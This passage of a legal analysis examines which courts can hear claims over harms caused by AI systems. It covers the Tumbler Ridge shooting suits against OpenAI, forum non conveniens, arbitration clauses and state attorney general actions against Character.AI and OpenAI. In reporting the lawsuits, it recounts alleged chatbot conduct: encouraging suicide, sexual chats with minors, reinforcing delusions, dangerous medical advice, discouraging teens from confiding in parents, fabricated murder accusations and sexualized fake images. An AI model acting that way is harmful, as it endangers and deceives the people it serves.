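Sookman's main criticism of the 2025 ruling was that every activity Justice Kimmel counted as business in Ontario was virtual. He cited two decisions of the Supreme Court of Canada, *Chevron* (2015) and *H.M.B. Holdings* (2021), which he read as confirming that a company carries on business in a place only if it is physically present there. Justice Kimmel did not mention either decision.

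*Van Breda* gives this argument some support. The Supreme Court said that carrying on business requires an actual presence, such as an office or regular visits, and not only a virtual one. But it added that the case did not require it to decide whether online trade could ever amount to presence. Both later cases were about enforcing judgments that the claimants had already won elsewhere, and neither involved a company selling an online service to large numbers of people in Ontario.

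The Canadian Press reported the result of OpenAI's appeal but not the court's reasons, and the result alone does not show that the judges rejected Sookman's argument. One link is enough for jurisdiction, so the judges could have relied on the alleged copying or the terms of use, whatever they thought about physical presence.

British Columbia's appeal court considered this question in a case about Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition service from photographs on the internet. The province's privacy commissioner had ordered Clearview to stop collecting images of people there. According to Blakes, the court held that the commissioner could have power over a company with no physical presence there if the company's own conduct was sufficiently connected to the province. That power did not end when Clearview suspended its service in Canada, because it kept collecting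 facial data from people in British Columbia. The case concerned a regulator's power, so it only indirectly supports a patient who wants to sue.

In the OpenAI case, the publishers had to establish a recognized link for each OpenAI company, and they failed to do so for four of them. Some lawyers have read the ruling too broadly, including in National Law Review's *No Office, No Problem* (2026), which suggests that Canadian courts may have jurisdiction whenever a company's services affect Canadian users or intellectual property.

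### From copyright to injuries

The Ontario ruling is about which court may hear a copyright claim, so it doesn't settle whether OpenAI was at fault. Some of its reasoning would still help people who have been injured, because a developer's subscriptions and advertising in the province are the same whether a newspaper or a patient is suing.

Injured people would also avoid the problem that ended the authors' case against Meta and that the publishers still face. Sookman points to Federal Court decisions holding that only the place where a copy is made matters for copyright's reproduction right.

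The most useful precedent for patients may be *Moran v. Pyle National*, a Canadian case from the 1970s. An electrician in Saskatchewan died of an electric shock while removing a light bulb made by an Ontario company. The company had no property in Saskatchewan and did no business there, because it sold its bulbs through distributors. The Supreme Court of Canada still let his family sue in Saskatchewan. Under the ruling, if a careless manufacturer can reasonably foresee that people will use its product in a place, the courts there can hear claims from people the product injures.

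If Alder Creek were in Ontario, this rule could let courts there hear a case against even the developer that only published its weights, because anyone who releases a general-purpose model for free download can foresee that people in Ontario will use it. The English manufacturer in *Nicastro*, which did not have to defend the case in New Jersey, would probably have had to do so in Canada.

But *Moran* involved a physical product, and a Canadian court might not treat a chatbot's advice the same way. The developer could also argue that the clinic company had changed the model so much that the careless act was the company's. The patients would need evidence on both points, although at this stage they would only have to show an arguable case.

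### Meta in Kenya

Kenyan judges have allowed three groups of claimants to sue Meta over Facebook's operations in Africa. From 2019 to early 2023, the outsourcing company Sama employed people in Nairobi to review Facebook posts from eastern and southern Africa. Meta had no office of its own in Kenya that did this work.

One of the reviewers, Daniel Motaung from South Africa, sued Sama and Meta in 2022. He alleged that he had been exposed to traumatic material without proper support and dismissed for trying to organize a union. Meta asked the employment court to remove it from the case, arguing that it was a foreign company with no residence or trade in Kenya. In February 2023 Justice Gakeri refused, holding that Meta was a proper party because some of the allegations were about its own conduct and the court still had to examine them.

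A second group of more than 180 reviewers sued after Sama ended its contract with Meta and laid them off. They alleged that the dismissals were unlawful and that Meta's new contractor had refused to hire them. The court allowed that claim against Meta as well. In an interim ruling in June 2023, another judge treated Meta as the reviewers' main employer because it supplied the work and the digital system they used to do it. Kenya's Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in both cases in September 2024, which allowed the cases to proceed to trial.

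The third case is closer to an AI claim because it partly concerns the algorithm that chooses which posts Facebook users see. In 2021, during the war in northern Ethiopia, Facebook users posted the name, photograph and workplace of Meareg Amare, an Ethiopian chemistry professor, along with threats against him. His son, Abrham Meareg, reported the posts to Facebook. Gunmen killed the professor outside his home that November. Abrham sued Meta in Nairobi in December 2022 with Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian human rights researcher who had also faced abuse on the platform, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organization.

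They alleged that Facebook's ranking system had promoted hateful and violent posts and that Meta had employed too few people to review them. They asked the court to order Meta to change the system and create a fund of about 200 billion Kenyan shillings (then about $1.6 billion) for victims of violence incited on Facebook. Meta replied that it was not registered in Kenya and that Kenyan courts had no power over it.

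Justice Mugambi of the High Court ruled in April 2025 that the case could go ahead. The professor had lived and died in Ethiopia, so the link with Kenya was the review work in Nairobi. The judge reasoned that the court could decide whether decisions made there had violated rights protected by Kenya's constitution.

At the time of that ruling, none of the three cases had produced a final judgment on whether Meta was at fault. The Kenyan rulings are also less useful against a developer whose operations are entirely abroad, because each involved people working in Nairobi on Meta's product.

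### The place of the damage in the European Union

The European rule comes from *Bier* (1976). A French mining company was dumping salt into the Rhine, and a Dutch plant nursery said that the water was damaging its crops. The European Court of Justice held that the nursery could choose to sue either where the pollution began or where the damage occurred.

The EU's Brussels I regulation still lets courts in the place where damage occurs hear cases against defendants based in other EU countries, whether or not the defendant aimed its conduct there. In *Pinckney* (2013), a French songwriter complained that a company in Austria had pressed CDs of his songs, which British firms then sold online. The Court of Justice held that French courts could hear the case simply because people in France could buy the CDs on a website. But a court with jurisdiction only on this basis can award compensation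 only for the damage in its own country.

The damage must also be direct. In *Marinari* (1995), the Court of Justice held that an Italian man who was arrested in England, after a bank there became suspicious of his documents, could not sue in Italy simply because he felt the financial loss at home.

EU countries mostly apply their own rules when the developer is based outside the EU. France has one of the broadest. Under Article 14 of its Civil Code, a French citizen can sue a foreign company in France even if the dispute has no other connection with the country. The resulting judgment may be hard to enforce in the United States, where courts can refuse to recognize a foreign judgment if the original court lacked a sufficient basis for jurisdiction.

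Consumers can also sue a company in their home courts over a contract if it directs its business at their country, even if it is based outside the EU. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, used this rule to sue Facebook's Irish company. In 2018 the Court of Justice held that he could sue in Austria over his own account, but could not use his consumer status to bring claims that other users had transferred to him. The rule would help Alder Creek's app users if the town were in Austria, but not the cyclist, who had no contract.

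A separate rule covers personal data. Article 79 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people sue a company for misusing their data either where the company has an establishment or where they live. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, learned that ChatGPT had falsely described him as convicted of murdering two of his children. The privacy group noyb helped him complain to Norway's data protection regulator in March 2025. Because the GDPR also applies in Norway, he could have brought a data protection claim in a Norwegian court instead. Patients who had received a wrong dose would usually need another rule, because their complaint would be about bad advice, not their data.

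### Permission to sue from England

Since the United Kingdom left the EU's court system, English courts have mostly used their own older rules for foreign defendants. A claimant generally needs the court's permission to serve legal papers on a company abroad. To get it, the claimant must show that the claim raises a serious issue to be tried, that it fits one of a list of categories called gateways, and that England is clearly the proper place to hear it.

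One gateway covers torts that cause damage in England. The UK Supreme Court interpreted it broadly in *Brownlie* (2021), a case about an English woman injured in a road accident on holiday in Egypt. The majority held that the pain and financial loss she still suffered at home counted as damage in England. The Ontario man in the water taxi might therefore have had a better chance in an English court, although he would still have had to show that England was the proper place for the trial.

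The gateway can also be used against online companies. In *Vidal-Hall v. Google* (2015), three people in England alleged that Google had secretly tracked their browsing through Apple's Safari browser and used the information to show them advertisements. Google, based in California, objected to being sued in England. The Court of Appeal upheld permission to serve the company abroad, accepting that misuse of private information was a tort and that the claimants could seek compensation for distress without proving financial loss. The facts resemble those of *Briskin*, but the English court did not need to decide whether Google had targeted England.

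### Where harm alone is enough

| Forum | Is harm suffered there enough? | What else matters |
|---|---|---|
| US state | No | The developer's own dealings with the state, and their relation to the claim |
| Ontario | No, but committing the wrong there creates a presumption | Whether the developer can show that the link is weak |
| Quebec | Yes | Whether another court is clearly more suitable |
| EU country, with a developer based in the EU | Yes, if the damage is direct | Some courts can award compensation only for local damage |
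| England | Yes, for the gateway | A serious claim, and England as clearly the proper place |
| Kenya | The Meta rulings did not rest on this | Work done in Nairobi on the company's product |

Quebec differs from the rest of Canada because its Civil Code gives its courts jurisdiction when the claimant suffered the injury in the province. A patient injured in Montreal would therefore not need to rely on the light bulb case to sue there.

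A rule based on where the harm happened is most useful to bystanders such as the cyclist, who can rely on the place of the crash without knowing how the developer sold its model. It is less useful to people whose own courts are weak or unsafe to use. Abrham's father was killed in Ethiopia during a war, and Abrham was living outside the country when he sued in Kenya. If Kenya's courts had considered only where the killing happened, they would have had little reason to hear his case.

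## When is the developer's home court the better place to sue?

Alder Creek's patients may have no local case against a developer that only published its model's weights, but they could still sue it in the state where it has its headquarters, whose courts can hear any claim against it. If they win there, they can usually collect without going to a second court. But they must hire distant lawyers, and they may have to persuade the judge that the case doesn't belong where people were hurt. Victims of the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, started a case at home and then sued a developer in its home state.

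### From British Columbia to San Francisco

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a staff member at the local secondary school, and then herself. About two dozen others were injured. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reported that, according to one of the complaints, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI closed the account in June 2025 but did not tell the police. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting.

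The two sides disagree about what happened inside OpenAI. The victims claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI says it concluded that the threat did not meet its threshold for calling the police. Later complaints alleged that the public relations team overruled the safety staff, which OpenAI denies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town in April for not alerting the police.

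Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who was shot three times, has a brain injury and is paralysed on one side of her body. Her family sued OpenAI for negligence in British Columbia in March but soon withdrew the case (Mach, 2026, *Broader remedies, no caps on damages*). On 29 April, her family and the families of other victims filed seven suits against OpenAI and Altman in the federal court in San Francisco. Their American lawyer, Jay Edelson, said that filing where the witnesses were would speed up the case (Chiang, 2026, *Tumbler Ridge families likely to seek US$1 billion in lawsuit against OpenAI*).

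Students, teachers and a principal who were at the school filed thirty more suits on 2 September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). On 21 September the province announced that it too had sued in California (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). By November there were 41 suits, including one by the local school district.

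### How much an injury is worth in each place

The victims' Canadian lawyer, John Rice, told Mach that the main reason for choosing California was money. A court in British Columbia can award at most about C$475,000 for pain and suffering, even for injuries as severe as Maya's. California generally has no such limit outside medical malpractice. Punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim, have never exceeded C$1.5 million in a Canadian civil case. American juries have sometimes awarded billions.

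The difference is greatest for parents whose child was killed. British Columbia's Family Compensation Act mainly replaces the financial support the dead person would have given the family, and a 12-year-old usually gives none. The victims' law firm says the children's estates cannot sue OpenAI for damages in British Columbia. In California, parents can seek compensation for losing their child's love and companionship.

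For survivors, the gap is smaller than these figures suggest. The Canadian limit applies only to pain and suffering, so Maya could also claim the full cost of her care and the earnings she will lose. American punitive awards are limited too, because the US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. Edelson plans to ask a jury for more than $1 billion for Maya. If a court capped punitive damages at nine times the compensation, she would need about $100 million in compensation to reach that total. Even $1 billion would be about 0.12% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March.

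The Supreme Court of Canada capped damages for pain and suffering at C$100,000 in three cases in the 1970s, and the cap has risen with inflation since. The judges reasoned that money cannot replace what a badly injured person has lost, so once an award covers the person's care in full, any further sum should only help make life more bearable. They also worried that society would pay for larger awards through insurance, and pointed to the United States as a warning. Rice thinks universal healthcare may be another reason for the cap, because many claims are against public bodies and large awards would come out of public money.

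British Columbia awards so little for a child's death because its rule comes from a nineteenth-century English law written for families who had lost a breadwinner. Neighbouring Alberta gives bereaved parents a fixed sum without requiring proof of financial loss. British Columbia's legislature could do the same, although a new law would probably come too late for the Tumbler Ridge families.

Even if the Tumbler Ridge families can sue in California, Canadian law could still determine their damages, because the judge must decide which place's law applies to each issue. In *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), the family of a Mexican man killed on a California road sued California drivers. California's highest court refused to apply Mexico's limit on damages because Mexico had no interest in protecting Californian defendants from claims by Mexicans. The Tumbler Ridge families can make the same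 argument about British Columbia. But the accident in Hurtado happened in California, and in a 2010 asbestos case the same court gave more weight to the law of the place where the victim was exposed.

### When a judge can send the case away

*Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981) is the leading American case on forum non conveniens, the rule for sending a case to a clearly more suitable court. Six people died when a small plane crashed in Scotland. The plane was made in Pennsylvania and its propeller in Ohio. The representative of the Scottish passengers' families sued the two manufacturers in the United States, and admitted choosing American courts because their law was more favourable. The Supreme Court allowed the trial judge to send the case to Scotland.

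A federal judge first asks whether an adequate court is available elsewhere. It must be possible to sue the defendant there, and companies usually meet this condition by agreeing to that court's jurisdiction. The court must also be able to offer a remedy. In *Piper*, the Supreme Court held that a less generous remedy is normally adequate, unless it is so poor that it is "no remedy at all".

The judge then decides how much weight to give the claimants' choice of court. Courts presume that people who sue at home have chosen a convenient place, but they are less willing to assume this about foreign claimants. Finally, the judge weighs private and public factors. The private ones are practical, such as where the evidence is, whether the court can compel witnesses to appear and what it costs to bring them. The public ones include the burden on local courts and jurors, each place's interest in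 the dispute and the difficulty of applying foreign law.

The defendant has to show that these factors strongly favour the other court. Judges have wide discretion, so an appeals court seldom overturns their decisions. A judge who sends a case away can set conditions, such as barring the company from arguing abroad that the claimants sued too late.

In theory, claimants can start again elsewhere, but few do so successfully, and many settle cheaply or give up. In 1987 the law professor David Robertson surveyed lawyers whose cases American courts had sent abroad, and found that fewer than 4% of the cases had reached trial there. The survey is old and covers only the lawyers who replied, but its result helps explain why companies fight so hard over the place of trial.

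### Does the Tumbler Ridge case belong in British Columbia?

OpenAI asked the San Francisco court to send the cases to British Columbia. It argued that the victims, the police, the shooter's mental-health providers and the school officials are all there, beyond the reach of a California court's orders, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). OpenAI also argued that the shooting raises questions about Canadian policing, gun laws and schools. British Columbia's interest in these questions "far outweighs California's generalized interest in regulating companies headquartered in the state", according to a filing quoted in Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026).

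The individual victims replied on 5 November that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the shooter's account was based in California. They also argued that British Columbia's rules on wrongful death would leave some families with very little.

OpenAI has the better argument on whether British Columbia's courts are adequate. The courts are competent and independent, and low damages alone do not normally make a court inadequate. The bereaved parents can argue that damages there would be so low that they amount to no remedy. But in *Lueck v. Sundstrand* (2001), the federal appeals court whose rulings bind the San Francisco judge accepted New Zealand as an adequate forum for the victims of a plane crash, even though the country's accident compensation scheme barred them from suing for damages.

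The victims have a stronger reply on the evidence. To prove negligence, they need to know who read the flagged conversations, what those people recommended and who overruled them. The company and most of those witnesses are in California. But to prove that OpenAI's silence led to the deaths, the victims must also show that the police would have acted on a warning, and the officers who could testify to that are in Canada. Canadian courts can order witnesses to give evidence for a foreign trial, so distance is less of an obstacle than OpenAI suggests.

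In *Piper*, the Supreme Court also gave weight to the manufacturers' difficulty in bringing Scottish parties into an American trial to share the blame. OpenAI could make the same argument about Canadian police or health services. British Columbia has weakened that argument by suing in California itself, which also makes it awkward for OpenAI to say that the province's interests require a Canadian trial. But a government's preference isn't decisive. After the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India sued in New York for the victims and said that its own courts could not handle the cases. The judge sent them to India, where the company settled for $470 million in 1989.

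In the newspapers' copyright case in Ontario, OpenAI had argued the opposite, that the United States was the better place for the trial. The two positions can be consistent, because OpenAI says the disputed training took place in the United States, while the shooting happened in Canada.

OpenAI's case for moving the trial looks weaker than the manufacturers' case in *Piper*, because people in California made the disputed decision. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley had not announced a ruling on the motion by early December 2026.

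### Did OpenAI have to warn the police?

While the motion on the place of trial was pending, OpenAI also asked the judge to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn anyone. McIntyre dates that motion to 18 November, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) describes a filing with the same argument on 7 December. A ruling for OpenAI on this point would hurt the victims more than a move to Canada, because they generally could not bring the same claims again.

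American law does not usually require people to stop someone else from committing a crime. California's highest court made a well-known exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), after a student told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman and later did. The court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

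Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, argued in October that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted as a kind of therapist for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI answered that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that the duty covers threats against a "readily identifiable person".

The comparison with therapy is hard to sustain in law, since a therapist has professional training and personally takes responsibility for a patient. The victims may have another argument. Under a general rule of negligence, someone who takes on a task to protect others must carry it out with reasonable care, and OpenAI monitored conversations for violence and had a threshold for calling the police. But this rule usually requires the defendant's conduct to have increased the danger, or someone to have relied on the protection, and the people of Tumbler Ridge did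 not know that OpenAI was watching the account.

A duty to warn could also lead developers to report thousands of people who write violent fiction or talk about dark thoughts but would never hurt anyone. Some people might stop asking for help. But without a duty, each company decides for itself when to call the police. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at safety systems are those who make money from them.

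OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. This supports its claim that the chatbot did not encourage her. The victims can cite the same numbers as evidence that the company's systems kept detecting a problem, although OpenAI says it did not know about the second account.

OpenAI also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, as it does books and video games. That defence fits the victims' claim that ChatGPT helped the shooter more closely than it fits their claim that OpenAI should have called the police, which concerns the company's failure to act on what it knew, regardless of what the chatbot said. The Florida judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech at an early stage of the case, but that ruling does not bind the California court.

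### Home courts that turn foreign victims away

Other people harmed abroad have had less success in a company's home courts. In *Matiko John*, Tanzanian families sued the Canadian mining company Barrick Gold in Ontario. They alleged that Tanzanian police guarding its North Mara gold mine had shot seven people dead and injured 13 others in 20 incidents between 2021 and 2023. Barrick indirectly owned 84% of the local company that ran the mine.

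In *Matiko John v. Barrick Gold Corporation* (April 2026), the Court of Appeal for Ontario upheld a decision that Tanzania was clearly the more suitable place to sue. Barrick accepted on appeal that its Toronto office gave Ontario's courts power over it, so forum non conveniens decided the case. The families said Barrick's human rights policies came from Toronto, but only 55 of the group's 23,000 employees worked there, and Barrick gave evidence that nobody in Canada had written the policies. The first judge had found that no one had identified "a single, truly relevant witness from Ontario".

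The availability of evidence mattered most. Barrick needed testimony from police officers and other eyewitnesses in Tanzania, and the first judge accepted expert evidence that Tanzanian courts would not make them testify for a Canadian trial. The families replied that they could not afford a case in Tanzania, where lawyers may not work for a share of the winnings. They pointed to *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), in which the UK Supreme Court let villagers from Zambia sue a mining group in England, partly because the villagers had no realistic way to fund the case at home. The Ontario judges held that access to justice was only one factor among several, and noted that none of the families had shown they had asked a Tanzanian lawyer or legal aid clinic for help.

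The families have asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear the case, according to *Immunity from liability for Canadian corporate giant Barrick Mining*, an article by Rights Action, a group that campaigns on mining abuses.

Home courts sometimes allow such claims. In *Garcia v. Tahoe Resources* (2017), British Columbia's appeal court let seven Guatemalan protesters sue a Canadian mining company whose guards had allegedly shot at them. The court saw a real risk that they would not get a fair trial in Guatemala. The people who sued Barrick failed to prove a similar risk in Tanzania.

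Suing where a company has its headquarters is therefore less useful if the important decisions were made elsewhere. The Tumbler Ridge victims are better placed than the Tanzanian families because they can name the California office where staff discussed the account. People harmed by a chatbot that a local firm built on a foreign model may be in a position more like that of the Tanzanian families, because the foreign developer could say that the important choices and witnesses were all in the country where the local firm worked.

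A developer's California headquarters does not guarantee a trial in California state court either. In *Doe v. Uber*, a 2024 case over alleged sexual assaults by drivers in other states, a California appeals court allowed judges to pause suits against the San Francisco company because courts elsewhere were more suitable, according to LexPlug's *Doe v. Uber Technologies, Inc.*

Foreign victims of human rights abuses once had another route into American courts, the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets foreigners bring claims in federal court for violations of international law. Members of the Falun Gong religious movement used it to sue Cisco, the California technology company, alleging that it had developed surveillance technology that helped the Chinese government find and persecute them. A federal appeals court allowed the claim that Cisco had aided and abetted those abuses to proceed.

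The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2026 in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe*. Justice Barrett wrote for six justices that courts may not create new rights to sue for violations of international norms, because that power belongs to Congress. Such suits could also interfere with foreign policy. A second statute, the Torture Victim Protection Act, lets victims sue someone who "subjects" a person to torture, but the Court held that it does not cover those who only assist the torturer.

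The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* concludes that the ruling largely ends aiding-and-abetting suits against companies whose products helped foreign governments commit abuses. This is a serious loss for people whom a government tracks down with American facial recognition software. The ruling does not directly affect the Tumbler Ridge cases, because negligence is a state-law claim. Victims of a foreign government could also sue for negligence, but they would still face forum non conveniens and the question of whose law applies.

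### When the terms of service choose the court

The Tumbler Ridge victims could choose which of two countries to sue in partly because the case is about someone else's account. A user who sues over their own account may have agreed to a forum-selection clause, which names the courts that will hear disputes, or to arbitration, in which an arbitrator decides the case instead of a court.

American courts usually enforce both forum-selection clauses and arbitration clauses. In *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), a passenger from Washington State was injured on a ship off Mexico, but a clause printed on her ticket sent all disputes to Florida. The Supreme Court held that the clause was valid even though nobody had negotiated it. In *Atlantic Marine* (2013), a dispute between two companies, it held that judges should enforce a valid clause in all but exceptional cases and should ignore the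 parties' own convenience. The Federal Arbitration Act gives arbitration clauses similar protection. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Court relied on the Act to let companies require individual arbitration and ban class actions.

A company must still show that the user agreed to the terms. Courts generally accept an "I agree" button beside a clear link to the terms, but often reject terms behind a small link at the bottom of a page. A clause can also fail if it is extremely unfair or does not cover the dispute.

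Arbitration is usually private, with little access to the other side's documents and almost no right of appeal. This suits a developer that wants to keep its internal records private. It can also be expensive for the developer, because the company often pays most of the fees. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 couriers, whose cases carried about $9.5 million in fees. Forty patients from Alder Creek would not generate enough fees to put similar pressure on a large AI developer.

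The cyclist in Alder Creek accepted no terms, so a clause in the developer's contract with its users would not normally bind him. But companies have tried to use unrelated accounts against people who sue them. In 2024 a man sued Disney after his wife died of an allergic reaction at a restaurant in a Disney shopping complex. Disney argued that he had to go to arbitration because he had once signed up for a trial of its streaming service, then dropped the argument after public criticism. If the cyclist had ever opened an account with the chatbot's developer, the developer could make the same argument.

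In January 2026, Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Elon Musk, sued Musk's company xAI in New York. She alleged that its chatbot, Grok, had made sexualized fake images of her for other users, including one based on a photograph of her at 14. xAI sued her in a federal court in Texas the same day, arguing that she had accepted terms of service requiring disputes to go to courts in northern Texas. It sought damages from her for breaking those terms.

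xAI's terms named courts outside both St. Clair's home state and California, where the company then had its headquarters. Her complaint was also about what other people had asked Grok to do, so someone who had never opened an account could have suffered the same harm. If a court applied the clause to her, having an account would determine where she could sue, even though the harm didn't depend on it. The threat of a countersuit could also discourage people with less money and publicity from suing.

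Children have a further defence, because in most American states they can cancel contracts they made while under 18. In 2024 a California appeals court let a child who had bought virtual currency in a video game escape an arbitration clause this way. But in *K.F.C. v. Snap* (2022), a federal appeals court held that the arbitrator, not a judge, had to decide whether an 11-year-old Snapchat user could avoid the contract. A Texas mother told a US Senate subcommittee in 2025 that Character.AI had forced her family into arbitration under a contract her son had supposedly accepted at 15. She said the company claimed the contract capped its liability at $100.

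Consumers outside the United States have more protection. In the EU, a clause agreed before a dispute begins generally cannot take away a consumer's right to sue at home. The UK has kept a similar rule. In *Douez v. Facebook* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada refused to enforce a clause that would have sent a British Columbia woman's privacy claim to California, partly because users cannot bargain with Facebook and have few real alternatives. In *Uber v. Heller* (2020), the court struck down a clause that required an Ontario food-delivery driver to arbitrate in the Netherlands and pay about US$14,500 in advance.

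In *Karpik v. Carnival* (2023), a class action over a COVID-19 outbreak on a cruise ship, Australia's highest court let a Canadian passenger stay in the case even though his ticket contract banned class actions and sent disputes to American courts. The court held that Australian consumer law made the class action ban void, although he had bought the ticket outside Australia.

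## Who can act for a whole community?

Suppose the developer's app also gave a slightly wrong dose to 500 more people across Alder Creek's state, costing each of them $400 in two days' lost pay and a blood test. An expert witness on how companies test AI models may charge that much for an hour. American injury lawyers usually work for a share of the winnings, often a third, and few would take a case that could earn them $133. The developer would face suits over the deaths and the worst injuries, but it would probably pay nothing for the other $200,000 of harm.

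Larger cases reach court but often end in private settlements. Character.AI did not disclose the terms of its settlement with Megan Garcia and other families, so the next family to sue cannot learn what the company paid or whether it promised to change anything.

### What an attorney general can do

A state attorney general can sue over all of this harm at once. Every state has a statute against unfair or deceptive business practices, which the attorney general enforces for the public. Kentucky, for example, can sue before anyone is hurt. According to its attorney general's *Complaint* (2026) against Character.AI's operator, the state may sue when it has "reason to believe" that a company is using, has used or is about to use such a practice, and that a suit would be in the public interest.

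The state also has less to prove than a victim. A patient who blames the developer's advertising must usually show that she relied on a false claim and was harmed as a result. In Florida, the state needs to show only that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers, without proving that it misled anyone.

Attorneys general can also sue to protect their residents' welfare, a power called *parens patriae* ("parent of the country"). In *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982), the US Supreme Court let Puerto Rico sue Virginia apple growers for discriminating against Puerto Rican workers. A government may use this power to protect the health and prosperity of its people in general, but not just to press a few individuals' private claims. Forty patients might be too few on their own, though courts also consider the indirect effects on other residents.

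Terms of service are also a smaller obstacle for public officials. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court let a federal agency sue an employer on behalf of a worker who had agreed to arbitration, because the agency itself had not. State courts, including California's, have applied the same reasoning to public officials. Under *Mississippi v. AU Optronics* (2014), a company cannot use the federal class action statute to move a suit that a state brings on behalf of its residents into federal court.

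If the state wins, the judge can order the company to change its conduct, repay customers or hand over profits. The largest sums often come from civil penalties, which courts count per violation. The maximum for a wilful violation is $2,000 in Kentucky and $10,000 in Florida, where a violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. The maximum total depends heavily on what the judge counts as one violation. In Florida, it would be $10 billion if the judge counted each of a million users, but $1 million if the judge counted 100 misleading advertisements.

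### Kentucky and Character.AI

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its two founders on 8 January 2026. He alleged that the company had presented its app as safe for children while its chatbots encouraged suicide and had sexual conversations with minors. He also accused it of using children's chats to improve its model without parental consent. He asked for penalties, the company's profits from the alleged conduct and a permanent order against deceptive practices. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* suggested that other states could adapt his arguments to their own statutes.

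The company had already announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. Coleman replied that children could get round the ban with a false birth date and that the company could drop a voluntary measure at any time. In Kentucky, breaking a court order under the consumer statute can cost up to $25,000 per violation.

In Pennsylvania, by contrast, the medical licensing board is the plaintiff in a 2026 suit against Character Technologies, as the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Notice to Defend* (2026) shows. Licensing law governs who may practise medicine, so a board does not normally have to wait until bad advice has injured someone, which would suit Alder Creek well.

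Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, which makes it doubtful that Kentucky will collect much. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to the technology, and another bidder offered $10 million for the consumer platform and its user data, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Penalties of $2,000 each for 15,000 violations would use up both sums, and in a liquidation under American bankruptcy law, ordinary debts are generally paid before penalties.

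States have more influence than individual victims when an AI developer goes bankrupt. Bankruptcy normally halts private suits against a company, but a state can continue an enforcement case and win orders, though it cannot collect money outside the bankruptcy process. In Character.AI's bankruptcy, the data for sale included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale, and at their urging the court ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman. In an earlier filing, they had warned that a buyer could reverse the limits on minors' chats, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

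### Nine states against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General alleged that OpenAI knew of ChatGPT's dangers but advertised it as safe and reliable, including for managing users' health. The state also brought claims for negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance. Florida law defines public nuisance broadly enough to include harm to public health. The state has little advantage over a private victim on the negligence and defective design claims, because it must still prove that ChatGPT caused the harm.

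Public nuisance is a bolder claim because it treats the damage to the community as a single injury that the company must pay to repair. Courts disagree about whether it applies to products. In 2021, the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover making and selling a lawful product.

Florida also wants an order stopping OpenAI from collecting minors' data without notice and parental consent, the privacy group EPIC reports in *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

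Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They alleged that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to hurt themselves or others. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Arizona also alleged ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents.

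The states want damages, penalties and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want limits on developing self-improving AI models unless the developer shows they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). This is an odd request under a consumer statute, which normally governs what a company sells and says, because a state judge would be supervising research in California on models that nobody in the judge's state had yet used.

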